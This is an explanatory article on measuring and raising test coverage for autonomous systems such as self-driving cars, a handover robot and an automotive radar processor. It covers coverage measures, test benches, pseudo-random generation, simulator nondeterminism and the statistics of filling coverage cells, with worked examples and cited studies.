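# Maximising test coverage of autonomous systems: pseudo-random, search-based, reinforcement-learning and high-throughput methods

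## Autonomous systems, test benches and what coverage measures

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without a person directing each step. Examples include self-driving cars, robots that work beside people in factories, inspection drones and the planning software aboard spacecraft. Engineers cannot test such a system in every situation it may meet, so they use test coverage to measure how much they have tested. A coverage measure consists of a list of things the tests should exercise and the share of them exercised so far. Much of the research on testing these systems is on methods that increase this share faster, which researchers often sort into four families: pseudo-random generation, search-based testing, reinforcement learning and high-throughput testing.

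### Why autonomous systems are hard to test

The system under test is the software, robot or vehicle whose behaviour testers are checking. Testers can at least write down what the inputs to a payroll program are, but a car's inputs include the road layout, the light, the weather, the condition of its own sensors and the movements of everyone nearby. Most of these vary continuously, and all of them can combine. *Coverage based testing for V&V and Safety Assurance of Self-driving Autonomous Vehicles* (Tahir and Alexander, 2021) describes the number of inputs as effectively infinite.

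Driving the car for a long time does not help much. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that a fleet of 100 cars would have to drive 275 million miles, over 12.5 years, to show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the true rate were exactly 1.09 per 100 million miles, the probability of driving $n$ miles without a death would be about $e^{-1.09 \times 10^{-8} n}$, which falls to 5% at roughly 275 million miles. The estimate therefore assumes that no one dies during the test. Each car would have to average about 25 miles an hour, day and night, and most of those miles would be uneventful.

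Other road users make testing harder because they react to the car. As Hawkins and Alexander (2019) point out in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car*, another driver responds to what the robot car does, which changes what the car senses and does next. A tester therefore cannot write a test as a fixed recording of inputs. A simulated pedestrian programmed to step off the kerb after four seconds will step in front of the car if it arrives on time, but too early if the car has slowed down for some other reason. Chance and colleagues class the car as a "responder", a system that reacts to whatever reaches its interfaces while pursuing its own task. Testing such a system properly requires simulated people who also react to the car.

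Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing*, describe the common design of an automated driving system as a chain of four modules. Sensing collects data from cameras, radar, laser scanners and satellite positioning. Perception identifies lanes, obstacles and traffic lights in the data, planning predicts where other objects will go and picks a trajectory, and control turns the trajectory into steering and braking. A malfunction in any module can make the whole system fail, and some failures appear only when the modules work together. Other systems have an end-to-end design, in which a single learned model turns sensor data directly into control commands, without the intermediate results that a tester could otherwise inspect. Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, had practitioners at a large carmaker rate twelve open questions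 about testing. The two highest-rated, at 4.40 out of 5 each, were how the choice between modular and end-to-end design affects the test strategy, and how to argue that testing of an end-to-end system is complete.

### The parts of a test bench

A test bench is the code around the system under test that generates tests, runs them, checks the results and records coverage. It forms a closed world, supplying everything the system senses and receiving everything it does. The idea comes from microelectronics, where verification can take up to 70% of the design effort, according to Chance and colleagues. At the University of Bristol, Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015) applied it to robots in *Coverage-Driven Verification*, reasoning that robot code resembles a chip because both have many blocks that work at once and pass messages to each other.

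The case study is a handover task in which a person and BERT2, a humanoid torso with two arms, assemble a table together. The person signals to the robot to begin. The robot picks up a piece, holds it out and signals that it is ready, and the person signals back. The robot then reads three kinds of sensor, which register whether the person has hold of the piece (pressure), whether the person's hand is near it (location) and whether the person's head is turned towards it (gaze). The robot opens its gripper if all three readings are right and otherwise holds on. The system under test is the control program for this task, which has 209 Python statements and is tiny compared with the software in a self-driving car.

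The generator creates the tests. In the Bristol bench, it puts together a sequence of actions for the simulated person, at random or according to rules, and chooses values for them. It uses pseudo-random numbers, which a formula computes from a starting value called the seed, so the same seed always produces the same test. Engineers can therefore repeat a test in which the robot failed, when they might otherwise never see that failure again.

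The driver carries out the test's actions one at a time, translating each into signals that the robot's program can receive and waiting for the robot when the test requires a response. The simulator, in this case Gazebo, computes the physics and connects to the robot code through a widely used framework called ROS. In the simulation, a floating head and hand represent the person. The robot code is the same program that would run on the physical machine. Araiza-Illan and colleagues count the simulator as part of the driver, though the two do different jobs.

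The checker, which software testers also call an oracle, decides whether a run met each requirement. It has one monitor per requirement, each a small state machine that stays idle until its precondition becomes true. The monitor for "release the object when the person is ready" starts when the sensors report that gaze, pressure and location are all correct, and returns a pass if the robot lets go within three seconds. Another monitor starts each time the program tells the robot's hand to close. It looks up the position of the person's hand in the simulator and returns a fail if the two hands are within five centimetres of each other. A monitor's result can be pass, fail, never triggered, or inconclusive, which means the simulation stopped before the check was complete. In 2 of 100 random tests, the simulated person activated the robot so late that the bench could not determine whether the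 robot had reached a decision.

The coverage collector records, for each run, which statements of the robot's program executed and which monitors started. Its most useful output is the set of coverage holes, the items on the list that no test has yet exercised. The Bristol bench had an obvious hole after 100 random tests. The robot had never released the object, so the code for releasing it had never run and the monitor for the first requirement had never started.

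An engineer who finds a coverage hole can generate more random tests, add rules that steer the generator, derive a test from a formal model of the task or, as a last resort, write the missing test by hand. Araiza-Illan and colleagues warn that more tests are not always the right response, because the hole may come from a bug in the robot's program, a badly stated requirement, or a test bench that cannot produce the conditions needed.

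### Abstract and concrete tests

The generator in this bench works in two stages. It first produces an abstract test, a sequence of actions without values, and then a concrete test, the same sequence with every parameter and timing filled in. Araiza-Illan, Western and colleagues (2015), in *Systematic and Realistic Testing in Simulation of Control Code for Robots*, a longer study of the same handover, give an example that runs roughly like this:

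| Abstract step | Concrete step |
|---|---|
| Activate the robot | Play voice command A1 for 5 seconds |
| Wait | Wait 40 × 0.05 seconds, so 2 seconds |
| Receive the robot's signal that the handover is starting | Wait for the signal for at most 60 seconds |
| Signal that the person is ready | Play voice command A2 for 2 seconds |
| Wait | Wait 10 × 0.05 seconds, so half a second |
| Look at the object | Move the head to a pose drawn from set ranges: offset 0.1 to 0.2, distance 0.5 to 0.6, angle 15 to 40 |

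One draw for the last row might give an offset of 0.1, a distance of 0.5 and an angle of 30. Another draw turns the same abstract test into a different concrete test. For part of their study, Araiza-Illan and colleagues ran each abstract sequence with 20 different draws.

The Bristol group chose the order of actions separately from the numbers because choosing both at once would make one large, awkward constraint problem. The split also helps in closing coverage holes, since some depend on the order of the actions and others on the numbers. The rest of a test matters little if the simulated person never activates the robot, so a rule fixes the first four actions to make sure this happens. The robot's time-outs depend on how long things take, so to trigger them the group kept the sequences unchanged and shortened the time limits in the concrete tests.

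### What the coverage measures count

All the measures share one formula. If $L$ is the list and $E$ is the set of things that the tests have exercised, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|E \cap L|}{|L|},$$

or covered items divided by listed items. A recent proposal for simulated driving, *WM-Cov* (2026), applies this form to each of several categories, such as the type of interaction and the mode of failure, applies it again to pairs of categories, and adds up the results with weights. Repeating an item leaves the score unchanged, and so does exercising something that nobody listed. Nearly everything therefore depends on what goes into $L$.

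For code coverage, $L$ holds parts of the program. These are the statements for statement coverage and the outcomes of each decision for branch coverage, so an "if" is fully covered only when the tests have made its condition both true and false. DO-178C, a standard for aviation software, calls for a stricter variant, modified condition/decision coverage. For a program that brakes when there is an obstacle ahead and the car is moving, the tests must show that each of these two conditions can change the outcome by itself.

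None of the code measures can show whether the tests included situations that the program has no code to handle. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, imagine a courier robot that swerves off an icy road to avoid a pile-up. It has adjusted its driving for grass, but the grass is covered in snow, and the robot slides towards a group of children with a sledge. If no line of the program deals with snow, a tester can execute every line without simulating snow.

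Under requirement coverage, or assertion coverage, a requirement is covered once a test has triggered its monitor, whether the monitor then returns a pass or a fail. This measure also misses the snow if nobody wrote a requirement about it. Alexander and colleagues attribute this to the difference between verification, which compares a system with its specification, and validation, which compares the specification with the world. Requirement-based testing is mainly verification.

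Cross-product coverage lists every combination of items from two or more sets. For the handover, Araiza-Illan and colleagues crossed eleven things the person might do with three things the robot might do. The person could fail to activate the robot, activate it but never say "ready", present any of the eight combinations of right and wrong gaze, pressure and location, or walk away in the middle. The robot could time out, release the object or keep hold of it. Of the 33 resulting pairs, 13 should never occur if the program is correct, so a test that produces one has found a bug. One such pair is the robot releasing the object to someone who never activated it. Tests of a correct robot can therefore cover at most 20 of the 33 pairs, about 61%, unless the tester first removes the impossible pairs from the list.

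A scene is a snapshot of the road, the street furniture, the weather and whatever is moving at that moment. A scenario is the development from one scene to the next, such as a lane change or following another car. For scenario coverage, $L$ is a set of scenarios fixed in advance, and testers of driving systems increasingly draw it from the operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to operate. *SCOUT* (2025) defines coverage as the degree to which a dataset includes all the environmental conditions, behaviours and hazards of that domain. BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, a standard for vehicles at automation level 3 and above, includes criteria for how well test cases cover the requirements and the operational domain. Alexander and colleagues object that testers tend to explore a few scenarios, each narrowly, when much of the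 interesting behaviour begins once the robot has left the expected course.

Their alternative is situation coverage, the share of a defined set of situations, internal and external to the system, that the tests have put the system in. An external situation might be an oncoming van on a wet road; an internal one might be a sticky wheel. Hawkins and Alexander treat a situation as a starting state plus rules for how it may develop, which leaves the order of events open. For their simulated car, they described each map by three distances: from the last junction to the target, from the target to the nearest obstacle, and from the car's start to the target. They divided each distance into six levels, giving 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 cells. A generator that discarded any map whose cell was already filled covered about 170 cells, roughly 80%. A plain random generator with the same computing time covered about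 78, or 36%. These figures do not show whether covering more cells also finds more faults.

A grid like this relies on a uniformity hypothesis, the assumption that one test in a cell can stand for every other test in that cell. Yet many very different maps share the same three distances, and Hawkins and Alexander say they chose these criteria mostly because they were easy to implement. Alexander and colleagues also distinguish macro coverage, which a tester can check from the map (for example, that it contains trees), from micro coverage, which requires watching the run (for example, to see that the car overtook a parked vehicle). Macro coverage is easier to plan for, but also easier to satisfy with undemanding tests. Both kinds apply to systems other than cars. *SASSI*, by Lesage and Alexander, applies situation coverage to robots that share a workspace with operators, and *SCALOFT*, by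 Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025), applies it to a drone flying in a mine.

Researchers do not yet use coverage terms consistently. Araiza-Illan and colleagues regard situation coverage as cross-product coverage under another name, restricted to external events. *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Franco-Vivo, 2025) measured scenario and situation coverage separately on a simulated road and concluded that the scenario figures added nothing to the situation figures. A claim that a test suite "reached 95% coverage" means very little without the list of items being counted.

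### One pedestrian crossing, five scores

An invented example, set on the road that Chance and colleagues simulated, shows how far the measures can diverge. The road is straight and 99 metres long, with a pavement on each side. The car travels at 9 metres a second, about 20 miles an hour, and needs 12 metres to stop. Chance and colleagues studied the requirement that the car must avoid a pedestrian whenever it can, so the monitor for this requirement starts only if somebody enters the car's path between 12 and 21 metres ahead. The upper limit is the stopping distance plus one second of travel. The car will hit anyone who steps out closer than 12 metres, whatever it decides, so such a test shows little about its decisions.

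Suppose the car's controller has ten statements, seven that run all the time and three that brake. The tester runs three tests, all in daylight on a dry road with a clean camera. In one, the pedestrian waits at the kerb and the car drives past. In the other two, the pedestrian crosses, first 15 metres ahead of the car and then 18 metres ahead; each time, the car stops and the test ends. The tester then considers two candidates for a fourth test. The first repeats the crossing at night, on a wet road, with a dirty camera, and the car again stops in time. The second takes place in daylight. The pedestrian steps out and turns back, and the car slows down and then picks up speed.

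| Measure | The list | Three daylight tests | With the night test added | With the turning-back test added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (statement) | 10 statements | 10/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Requirement | Avoid a pedestrian in the zone; drive on past one who stays on the pavement; regain speed once the lane is clear | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |
| Cross-product | Pedestrian waits, crosses or turns back × car keeps speed, slows or stops | 2/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 |
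| Scenario | Waits; crosses; turns back; steps out from behind a parked van | 2/4 | 2/4 | 3/4 |
| Situation | Day or night × dry or wet × camera clean or dirty | 1/8 | 2/8 | 1/8 |

The same three tests score between 12.5% and 100%, depending on the coverage measure. Code coverage is complete from the start, even though the controller has no code for wet roads, so it can't help the tester choose between the two options for a fourth test. The night test, which might well matter most for safety, raises only the situation score. The second daylight crossing raises no score, because 15 metres and 18 metres count as the same in every list.

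A failure can also raise coverage. If the car had failed to detect the pedestrian at night and driven on, the pair "crosses, keeps speed" would have entered the cross-product table for the first time. Coverage would have risen to 3/9, and the checker would have recorded a collision.

### Where the four families come from

The four-family list comes from the systematic review by Tahir and Alexander at the University of York. They searched five databases for work from the decade up to August 2019, stopping each search after ten irrelevant titles in a row, and found 125 papers. Screening by title and abstract left 89. A full reading left 26, mostly because many papers on testing autonomous vehicles used no coverage measure. Of the 26, 12 used requirement coverage, 8 scenario coverage and 6 situation coverage. Twelve of the 26 did not name the measure they used.

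Tahir and Alexander then assigned each paper to one technique for raising coverage. They placed twelve under pseudo-random generation, ten under search-based testing, three under reinforcement learning and one under high-throughput testing. Twenty-three papers relied on simulation alone, one on hardware alone and two on both.

These numbers are small and describe a young field in 2019, so they do not rank the methods by how well they work. Two of the three reinforcement-learning papers are parts I and II of a single study, and the only high-throughput paper is about space systems. The labels are also rough. The longer Bristol handover study is listed under pseudo-random generation, although it also derived tests from a formal model.

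Later reviews classify the methods differently. Song and colleagues screened 1,389 papers for what the carmaker's engineers most wanted to know about end-to-end driving systems, and kept 17. Sixteen of these are about generating critical scenarios, which are likely to bring out unsafe behaviour. Eight use search or constraints, four reinforcement learning, two generative models and two adversarial perturbation, which alters an existing image or scene until the driving model errs. Pseudo-random and high-throughput testing do not appear as categories. The selection is too narrow to show whether one family of methods has overtaken another since 2019, but it includes two approaches missing from the older list. One of these, the use of generative models, has grown quickly, and *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) draws on 91 studies. Only one of Song and colleagues'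 17 papers dealt with completeness, and it remained unclear what coverage target to set and what level is realistic.

The list of four is nevertheless still used, and Franco-Vivo repeats it in 2025. It remains a convenient way to divide the older methods because the families differ in the information they use to choose the next test. A pseudo-random generator, in its plain form, uses only a seed and rules the tester wrote beforehand. A search-based method uses the scores of earlier tests, keeping and varying those that came closest to the tester's goal. A reinforcement-learning test agent uses what it observes during a run and the rewards that followed its earlier actions, so it can choose a simulated pedestrian's next move while the test is running. High-throughput testing, which in this literature means combinatorial testing rather than fast simulation, tracks which combinations of parameter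 values no test yet includes, and can choose all the tests before the first one runs.

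## Pseudo-random test generation

Pseudo-random generation is the simplest of the four families, and researchers usually use it as the baseline for the other three. A program draws a value for each parameter of a test, such as the number of junctions on a map or the moment a pedestrian steps out, then runs the test and draws again. In the basic form, no test depends on the results of another.

### Seeds and repeatable tests

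In a toy version of the formula that turns a seed into numbers, each number comes from the one before it by

$$x_{k+1} = (5x_k + 3) \bmod 16,$$

where "mod 16" means the remainder after division by 16. A seed of 7 gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. Dividing by 16 turns these into fractions between 0 and 1, which the program can scale to any range. The first fraction, 0.375, would put a pedestrian about 37 metres along a 99-metre road. The toy formula starts repeating itself after 16 numbers. Practical generators run for vastly longer before they repeat, but they work in much the same way.

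A tester who has the seed can rerun a failing test with more logging, and again after the fix. Hawkins and Alexander used two seeds for their simulated car at York. The external seed fixes the map, the obstacles, and the car's starting point and target. The internal seed fixes the choices made during the run, such as which way the car first turns at a new junction. A tester who has both seeds can regenerate a run exactly.

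A seed reproduces the same test only if the generator has not changed. In *Novelty-Driven Verification*, Blackmore, Hodson and Schaal describe this problem on a radar processor made by the chip company Infineon. Engineers kept adding rules to stop the generator from producing settings the chip did not support. After each change, old seeds produced different tests, and seeds that had once raised coverage no longer did. The engineers solved this by saving every generated test as a file for the simulator to read.

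### When the same test gives a different result

The same test can run differently each time because the simulator may not be deterministic. Many driving simulators use game engines, whose developers prioritise speed over exact repeatability. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) investigates the causes. An engine may divide its work among several processor cores, which do not always finish in the same order. Some engines also set the length of each physics step by how long the previous frame took to draw, so the simulated physics varies slightly with the computer's speed. Rounding errors, which people often blame, cause differences only when something else changes the order of the calculations, because a computer that does the same sums in the same order makes the same errors every time.

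Chance and colleagues then repeated six short scenes 1,000 times each in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. They used the settings recommended for repeatability and gave every car and pedestrian a fixed path. In scenes with only pedestrians, the positions agreed to within a trillionth of a metre. When a car hit a pedestrian, the standard deviation of a car's position reached 59 centimetres. The position of a second car, which was not involved in the collision, also began to vary between runs about five seconds later. When Chance and colleagues ignored everything after a collision and left out runs in which the computer was more than 75% busy, the largest deviation fell to 0.98 centimetres, just inside their tolerance of one centimetre.

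They advise testers to fix every seed and the physics step, make the simulator wait for the driving software at each step, and keep the same software versions throughout. Random testing is attractive partly because a tester can run many tests at once, but the limit on load restricts this, since packing too many simulations onto one machine may make each of them less repeatable.

Those scenes contained no driving software. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 standard CARLA scenarios ten times each with TransFuser++, an end-to-end driving model. Of these, 96 (43.6%) were flaky, meaning that the result changed between runs. This criterion is strict, since one collision in the first run and two in the second make a scenario flaky, even though the car failed both times. Still, collisions with other vehicles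 were among the results that varied most. In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two recordings of the same test differed within the first three observations, which suggests that most of the variation starts when CARLA sets up the scene. In MetaDrive, a lighter simulator without pedestrians or cyclists, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The driving software and scenarios also differed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the simulator.

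Osikowicz and colleagues distinguish this kind of variation from randomness that a simulator's developers deliberately add, such as a laser scanner that occasionally loses a point or background drivers who choose their next move at random. A seed controls this intended randomness but not the order in which processor cores finish their work.

Flaky simulators can have a large effect on test results. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, generated random tests for five combinations of simulator and driving system. Depending on the combination and the requirement, between 1% and 74% of the tests passed in some runs and failed in others. In one CARLA test, the car avoided a bicycle in the first run and hit it in the second. In another, the car left the road in one run for no visible reason, entered a car park and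 crashed into a building. Amini and colleagues also compared running each random test once with running it several times and keeping the worst score. Rerunning uncovered between 12 and 888 more failures. Some of this gain is built in, because keeping the worst of several runs can only add failures, but it does show that a single run per test can miss many tests that the car can fail.

Variation can also come from sources other than the simulator. In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) worked with a lift dispatcher that uses a randomised optimiser, a small rover whose software components exchange messages with varying delays, and a robot arm whose control model turns random noise into movements. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs with identical settings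 differed even without simulated sensor noise, partly because the components did not run in step.

Flakiness also complicates debugging. Delta debugging shortens a failing test by removing pieces and rerunning the rest to see whether it still fails. If a flaky test passes on a rerun, an engineer can't tell whether the removed piece mattered or the failure just didn't happen that time. Valle and colleagues therefore repeated runs and compared the results statistically. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the deleted parts had added irrelevant variation. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) instead puts more trust in a test when separate simulators agree on its result.

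### From uniform sampling to constraints

Uniform sampling is equally likely to pick any value in a range. The invented road from the earlier example is 99 metres long, and the car travels at 9 metres a second, so the drive takes 11 seconds. The car needs 12 metres to stop. Suppose a pedestrian waits near the far end and steps out at a uniformly random moment during the drive. The requirement to avoid the pedestrian applies only if the car is then 12 to 21 metres away, which is true for one second, so on average only one test in eleven checks the requirement.

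Weighted sampling makes some values come up more often than others. The tester could make half the pedestrians step out during that one second and spread the other half over the remaining ten. Weights can also change during testing. Tahir and Alexander (2021), in *Intersection focused Situation Coverage-based Verification and Validation Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a generator for CARLA that tests a car at a T-junction, where a second car is on course to meet it. For each test, the generator picks one of 12 combinations of routes and one of six levels for each of eight conditions, such as fog, rain and road friction. It counts how often each level has come up and makes the rarer ones more likely.

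This balances the levels of each condition separately, but the conditions have $12 \times 6^8$ combinations, or about 20 million, which is too many to cover in simulation. Tahir and Alexander put several faults into the car's software and found that the weighted generator triggered about as many as plain random generation. But they argue that the weighted generator revealed more about the car's weaknesses in unusual conditions.

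In constrained random generation, the tester writes rules that every test must obey. An unconstrained generator could place the pedestrian inside a lamp post or start the car on top of another vehicle. *Hybrid Intelligent Testing in Simulation-Based Verification* (Masamba, Eder and Blackmore, 2022) defines an effective test as one that is both legal, meaning allowed by the specification, and useful for reaching behaviour that is otherwise hard to trigger. A rule that keeps cars from overlapping helps make tests legal, and a rule that the pedestrian must step out during the critical second makes them more useful. The Bristol group, which compared unconstrained, constrained and model-based tests of its handover robot, needed a rule of the second kind to make sure the simulated person activated the robot.

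The easiest way to enforce a rule is to draw a test and discard it if it breaks the rule. If a fraction $a$ of draws is legal, each legal test takes $1/a$ draws on average. With ten independent rules that each exclude half the draws, only one draw in 1,024 is legal. Industrial tools therefore use constraint solvers, which find combinations of values that satisfy all the rules and choose among them. The York generator makes a limited number of attempts to place each object and leaves the object out if none succeeds. This keeps generation fast but probably makes crowded maps rarer than the tester intended.

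If the rules are too loose, engineers spend time on failures that do not matter. On the first version of Infineon's radar processor, many failing tests used settings that the specification had not ruled out, even though the chip did not support them and the customer did not need them. Rules that are too tight may be worse, because they can exclude a test that the system would have failed, and the results will not show this.

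### How many random tests coverage takes

Suppose that a random test has probability $p$ of landing in some region, for instance a cell in a situation grid. If the tests are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them miss it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-p)^n.$$

For one of 216 equally likely cells, $p = 1/216$. After 216 tests, there is about a 37% chance that the cell is still empty. Reducing this to 5% takes 646 tests. For small $p$, the number of tests needed for 5% is close to $3/p$, so a situation that comes up once in a million tests requires about three million.

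The same formula applies to reruns of a flaky test. If the car fails a test in 10% of runs, the chance that ten runs show no failure is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios, each run ten times, before the main experiment. This would reveal the kind of flakiness they found in CARLA but could easily miss a rarer kind. In an early trial by Chance and colleagues, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than about ten centimetres. Ten runs would miss such a deviation 97% of the time.

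Filling every cell takes much longer than filling a given one. When $k$ of $N$ equally likely cells are full, the next test fills a new cell with probability $(N-k)/N$, so the average wait is $N/(N-k)$ tests. Adding up these waits from the first cell to the last gives

$$E[T] = N\left(1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1N\right).$$

For $N = 216$ this is about 1,290 tests. Covering the first half of the cells takes about 149 tests. Covering the last ten takes about 633, nearly half the total, and the last cell alone takes 216.

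Real cells are rarely equally likely, which makes the end slower still. Suppose that 108 of the 216 cells are each ten times as likely as the other 108. Each rare cell then has a probability of 1/1,188, and filling all the rare ones takes

$$1188\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1{108}\right) \approx 6{,}250$$

tests on average. By then the common cells will almost certainly have been full for a long time. The total is nearly five times what it would be with equal cells, although the list has not grown. In general, the average can never be lower than $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest cell. A single cell that comes up once in 100,000 tests therefore pushes the average to at least 100,000, however easy the other 215 are. If a cell is impossible, no number of tests will do.

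### The York car and its 216 cells

The grid of 216 cells comes from Hawkins and Alexander's simulated car, which has to find a target on a small road network without hitting anything, leaving the road or crossing into the other lane unnecessarily. Their generator randomly chooses the number of junctions on a map, how the roads connect them, and the positions of the parked cars, moving cars, car under test and its target.

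To raise coverage, Hawkins and Alexander added a filter that discards any map whose cell is already full. This saves computing time because drawing a map takes far less time than simulating one. The program generated 20,000 maps but simulated only about 170 of them, and they repeated the procedure five times. Given the same amount of computing time, a random generator without the filter simulated 218 maps on average and filled about 78 cells.

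If the cells had been equally likely, 218 random maps would have filled about 137 of them. The shortfall shows that the generator strongly favoured some kinds of map, even though each step of building one was random. In the filtered runs, 20,000 maps would have filled all 216 cells many times over if the cells had been equally likely, but about 46 stayed empty. Those cells must be very rare or impossible, and discarding duplicates doesn't make a rare map any more likely on the next draw.

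Hawkins and Alexander also tested whether the extra coverage revealed more faults. They had written 20 faults into the car's software, such as placing a waypoint slightly too far north-east or halving the range at which the car detects road markings. They used the seven easiest to trigger and ran each map once with each of these.

| | Plain random | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Maps simulated | 218 | about 170 |
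| Cells filled, of 216 | about 78 | about 170 |
| Faults found, of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average faults revealed per map | 4.50 | 5.05 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | about 20% | about 27% |

The filter more than doubled coverage but found no additional faults, because both methods found them all. Each filtered map revealed faults slightly more often, but the plain generator ran more maps in the same time. Multiplying the averages gives about 980 fault-revealing runs without the filter and 860 with it. In a further experiment that varied coverage, the differences in coverage explained only about 17% of the variation in how often runs revealed a fault.

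The filter's clearest advantage was in detecting two faults that affect only overtaking, for which its detection rate was 16 percentage points higher. Hawkins and Alexander attribute this to longer journeys, since a car that drives further is more likely to have to overtake. A random generator weighted towards distant targets might have done just as well without a grid.

However, the experiment could hardly have shown a large difference, because random testing already found all seven faults. The car also had an accident in around a third of runs even when no fault had been added, so the program sometimes recorded a map as having found a fault that had not caused the accident. Hawkins and Alexander expect coverage to help more with mature software, whose remaining faults depend on several conditions at once. That is plausible, but neither their study nor the later one in CARLA tested it.

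### The last holes in a radar processor

Infineon's radar processor, part of its driver-assistance chips for cars, shows how much effort filling the last few coverage holes can take in industry. The processor has 290 settings and turns radar readings into estimates such as an object's distance and direction. Some coverage items concern the settings themselves, and engineers can fill those directly. The difficult ones concern internal states of the chip, which are related to the settings in complicated ways.

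According to Blackmore and colleagues, full coverage usually takes about two million constrained random tests. Each takes two hours to simulate on average, for a total of four million hours, or nearly six months on about 1,000 machines. During this time, engineers also spend many person-months studying coverage holes and writing constraints to reach them. About 3,000 of the tests, roughly one in 650, are enough to reproduce full coverage, but nobody could have identified them before running the simulations.

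The York filter would not help here. A program can read a map's cell off the map, but it can't read off the settings which internal states a radar test will reach. Blackmore and colleagues therefore used novelty as a substitute, on the assumption that a test unlike all earlier ones is more likely to reach something new. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it, on the settings of the tests already simulated. The network reconstructs familiar combinations well and unfamiliar ones badly. If $x_j$ is the $j$-th of $m$ input values that describe a test and $\hat{x}_j$ is its reconstruction, the novelty score is the mean squared error

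$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2.$$

The program picks the 1,000 tests with the highest scores, adds them to the simulated set, retrains the network and repeats.

Blackmore and colleagues tried this on about 85,500 stored tests whose coverage they already knew, and compared it with the best of ten random orders.

| Coverage reached | Tests in random order | Tests chosen by novelty | Saving |
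|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
| 95% | 13,600 | 5,400 | 60% |
| 99% | 52,350 | 21,300 | 59% |
| 99.5% | 63,500 | 25,400 | 60% |
| 99.95% | 85,150 | 51,800 | 40% |

With random ordering, coverage grows more slowly as it rises, as expected when some cells are less likely to be hit than others. The first 87% of coverage takes 3,000 tests, and going from 95% to 99.95% takes over 70,000. Selecting tests by novelty reaches every level in the table with fewer tests, but it is slower over the last stage, taking 26,400 additional tests to go from 99.5% to 99.95%, compared with 21,650 in random order. At 99.95%, three of 5,992 items remained uncovered, few enough for an engineer to deal with by hand.

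If the 60% saving carried over to a whole project, it would cut two million simulations to 800,000 and save about three months. But savings were easier to achieve with this pool than they would be in a real project, because Blackmore and colleagues had added the 3,000 or so tests known to complete the coverage. These made up 3.6% of the pool, compared with about 0.15% of the tests generated in the real project.

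*Using Neural Networks for Novelty-based Test Selection to Accelerate Functional Coverage Closure* (Zheng, Eder and Blackmore, 2022) repeated the experiment on the same processor with a longer coverage list and a stricter baseline, the 50th best of 5,000 random test orders, which beats 99% of them. The autoencoder still needed 41% fewer tests on average to reach 99.5% coverage. The paper also tried a network that learns from coverage results how rare each test's coverage items are. This network did better at 99% coverage, saving 48% of tests on average against the autoencoder's 44%, but slightly worse at 99.5%, where its savings varied widely between trials. Running the autoencoder to full coverage took about 21 hours of computing, roughly as long as simulating ten tests.

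The saving is therefore real, but probably less than 60% against a strong baseline. Neither study measured whether novel tests find more bugs. Masamba and colleagues also note that a test can be unusual without reaching any of the remaining coverage holes. They propose starting with ordinary constrained random tests, which may expose bugs nobody was looking for, and switching to a learned selector once coverage gains slow.

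### Where random generation is strong and where it fails

Plain random tests don't depend on each other, so a tester can run them in any order on as many machines as are available. Generating a test also takes little time; for the radar processor, it took seconds, compared with hours for the simulation. The method needs no theory of how the system will fail, so it can expose failures that nobody thought of. Someone still has to make assumptions when choosing the parameters and their ranges, but Hawkins and Alexander suggest that people who describe a whole space of situations are less likely to repeat the programmers' mistaken assumptions than people who write individual tests.

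Random tests can also support statistical claims if they sample situations in the same proportions as real use. If $n$ independent tests produce no failures, the probability of failure per test is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, which follows from setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. After 10,000 simulated trips without a failure, the failure rate is probably below one in 3,300 trips. This bound applies only to the simulation and that particular mix of trips.

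Weighted tests can support an estimate as well, if the tester corrects for the weights:

$$\hat{p} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{g(x_i)}.$$

Here $F_i$ is 1 if test $x_i$ failed and 0 if it passed, $f$ is the test's probability in real use, and $g$ is its probability under the generator. In the pedestrian example, the critical second has a probability of 1/11 under uniform timing and 1/2 under the weighted generator. If uniform timing matches real life, each failure in that second counts as 2/11 of a failure. This simple correction doesn't work for the York filter, because whether the filter keeps a map depends on which maps came before.

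The strength of random generation as a baseline depends mostly on how rare the targets are. It was a strong baseline at York, where the faults showed up on so many maps that a couple of hundred were plenty, but a weak one on the radar processor, where some items appeared only after tens of thousands of tests. The number of reruns also matters. Amini and colleagues warn that studies often rank methods by the number of failures they find, which changed greatly in their own experiments when they ran each random test more than once. A new search-based or reinforcement-learning method that appears to beat random testing in a flaky simulator may therefore owe part of its lead to the number of reruns.

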